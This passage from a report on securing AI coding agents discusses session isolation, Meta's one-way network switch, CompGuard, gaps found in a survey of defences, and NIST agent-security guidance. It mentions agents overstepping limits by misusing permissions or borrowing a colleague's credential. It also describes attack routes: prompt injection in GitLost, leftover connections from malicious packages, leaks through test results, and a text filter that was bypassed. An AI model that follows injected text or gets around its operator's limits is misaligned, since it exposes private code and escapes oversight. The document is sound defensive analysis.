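| Publication | [B] and [C] | Fixed software opens the pull request and posts the reply | The public messages |

The repair session has no GitHub token and no private code. Meta's example of a web research assistant also suggests running the browser in a sandbox with no saved logins. A hijacked agent in this session could contact an attacker but would have nothing secret to send.

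The publication session avoids [A] only because it contains no model. It copies the patch and the reply to GitHub without interpreting them. If the company used an agent to improve the wording, that agent would have write access while reading text that strangers had influenced, and all three properties would be combined again.

Three things still have to cross the boundaries, including the patch, which is code that a stranger may have influenced. The test session runs the patch beside the paid product. With no network access, the patch can leak data only through the test result. That limits the leak to one bit per run, provided the software returns only pass or fail, without details such as an error message or the time each test took.

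The package has to cross too, because the patch won't run without it. The company should check the package's name and version against its dependency policy before running the private tests, so that no unapproved package runs beside private code. If an agent discovers overnight that it needs a package, it may have to wait until morning for approval.

The draft reply is safer to pass on. The agent wrote it before anyone opened the paid product, so it can't contain that product's code. It may still be rude or wrong, and restricting where it can be sent wouldn't prevent that.

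This arrangement hinders the repair agent most when the private tests fail, because it learns only that something went wrong and has to guess the cause. The company could put another agent in the test session to study the errors, but that agent's explanation would also be private, so an employee would have to decide how much of it the repair agent may see. The public reply also can't mention anything learned from the paid product, even when that would help the reporter.

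Meta's one-way switch leaves the agent more useful. The agent begins with web access and no private data. It researches the format, fetches the package, and writes a patch and a reply. The harness saves both, permanently turns off outside communication, and only then gives the agent access to the paid product. The agent can now read full error messages and correct its patch, with its earlier research still in context.

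The switch has to close every route out. A malicious package might have left a program running with a connection already open. CompGuard removes this kind of leftover by killing a tool's processes. MCP servers and search tools may have their own connections, and the agent must not keep a token that another service would accept.

After the switch, everything the agent writes may contain private information. If the saved patch passes unchanged, a fixed program can publish it and reveal little more than that it passed. If the agent has revised the patch, a person needs to check the new version before it is published. The agent also can't look up another web page or fetch a second package once it has seen the error. Separate sessions therefore suit a job that must finish unattended, while the switch suits a harder bug that an employee will review anyway.

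Neither arrangement prevents a planted vulnerability, so someone still has to review the code before merging it.

### Shared benchmarks and mistaken policies

A company choosing among these mechanisms has little evidence about which combination works best. Rashidi identified five gaps in the July 2026 survey of 39 papers, and the lack of common tests may matter most to a buyer. The survey includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, but none of them compares an isolation system with an access control system on the same attacks.

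Testing each layer separately can't show how much a second layer adds. Suppose a sandbox and a permission system each miss 10% of attacks. Together they would miss 1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if they missed the same attacks.

The two November proposals don't close the gap. Shah and Kathrotia compare CompGuard with CaMeL and PORTICO by listing their features, without running them on the same tasks. Hegelich and colleagues did run rival policies, but they wrote those policies and the test cases themselves. In their larger survey, Jha and colleagues also call for shared benchmarks and conclude that most defences address isolated threats and rely on a model's judgement.

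Rashidi also found that every access-control system in the survey depends on a correctly written policy. The researchers study whether the software enforces the rules, but not what happens when the rules are too generous. In GitLost, somebody had given the workflow access to the organisation's private repositories, and the software allowed it to use that access. CompGuard's guarantees likewise depend on the tools' declarations being correct. A developer in a hurry may declare a whole domain when the tool needs only one address.

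Rashidi thinks such mistakes could cause at least as much real-world harm as failures of enforcement, and proposes studying the policies people actually write. Chen and Lin's denylist study arguably makes a start. The harnesses could block every command on the lists, but the people who wrote the lists had left commands out.

Rashidi's other gaps concern connections that researchers have missed:

- Developers of new defences don't retest them with the workarounds already found for command denylists. CompGuard's tests include a small exception. When Shah and Kathrotia replaced kernel enforcement with a text filter, one kind of command attack succeeded in 19 of 30 trials, compared with 17 of 30 with no defence at all.
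- Researchers study files that change after a check separately from tools that change after approval. In both cases the agent acts on something other than what someone checked, as it did in Plugin4Shell. Checking again immediately before use might help with both.
- Access-control systems don't address overeager actions, where the agent misuses a permission it legitimately has. Rashidi suggests replaying recorded cases through these systems to see how many they would stop.

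Eight of the survey's 17 categories contain only one paper, and Rashidi infers several gaps from the absence of citations or joint tests, so relevant work may exist outside the sample. Still, the missing comparisons make it harder to decide which defences to combine.

### NIST's work on agent security

Common standards could eventually help with both the tests and the policies. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public consultation, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to address how agents work together, prove their identity and stay secure, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source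 protocols and research on agents' security and identity, according to Executive Gov.

In May, NIST published an overview of the consultation, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). A blog series on identity and authorisation followed, with the second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appearing on 27 October. Identity matters for tracing an agent's actions because a log is of little use if several agents share one account.

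The most practical document so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. They include checking that monitoring works, keeping evidence, and strengthening containment before an agent resumes. The main audience is organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) described the federal guidance released in October as the government's most detailed on securing sandboxes for model tests.

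The practices define a "control incident" more narrowly than the calendar company needs. The term covers only cases where an agent gets around its operator's limits by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. An agent that borrows a colleague's credential on its own initiative could fall under this definition. GitLost would not, because the agent followed instructions in the attacker's text. A company that adopts the practices for a coding agent should therefore also plan for prompt injection.

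On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce their effects, with a focus on agents. It is meant to give later standards and guides common terms, and the public can comment until 18 December. Shared terms would make studies easier to compare, but researchers would still have to test their defences against the same attacks.
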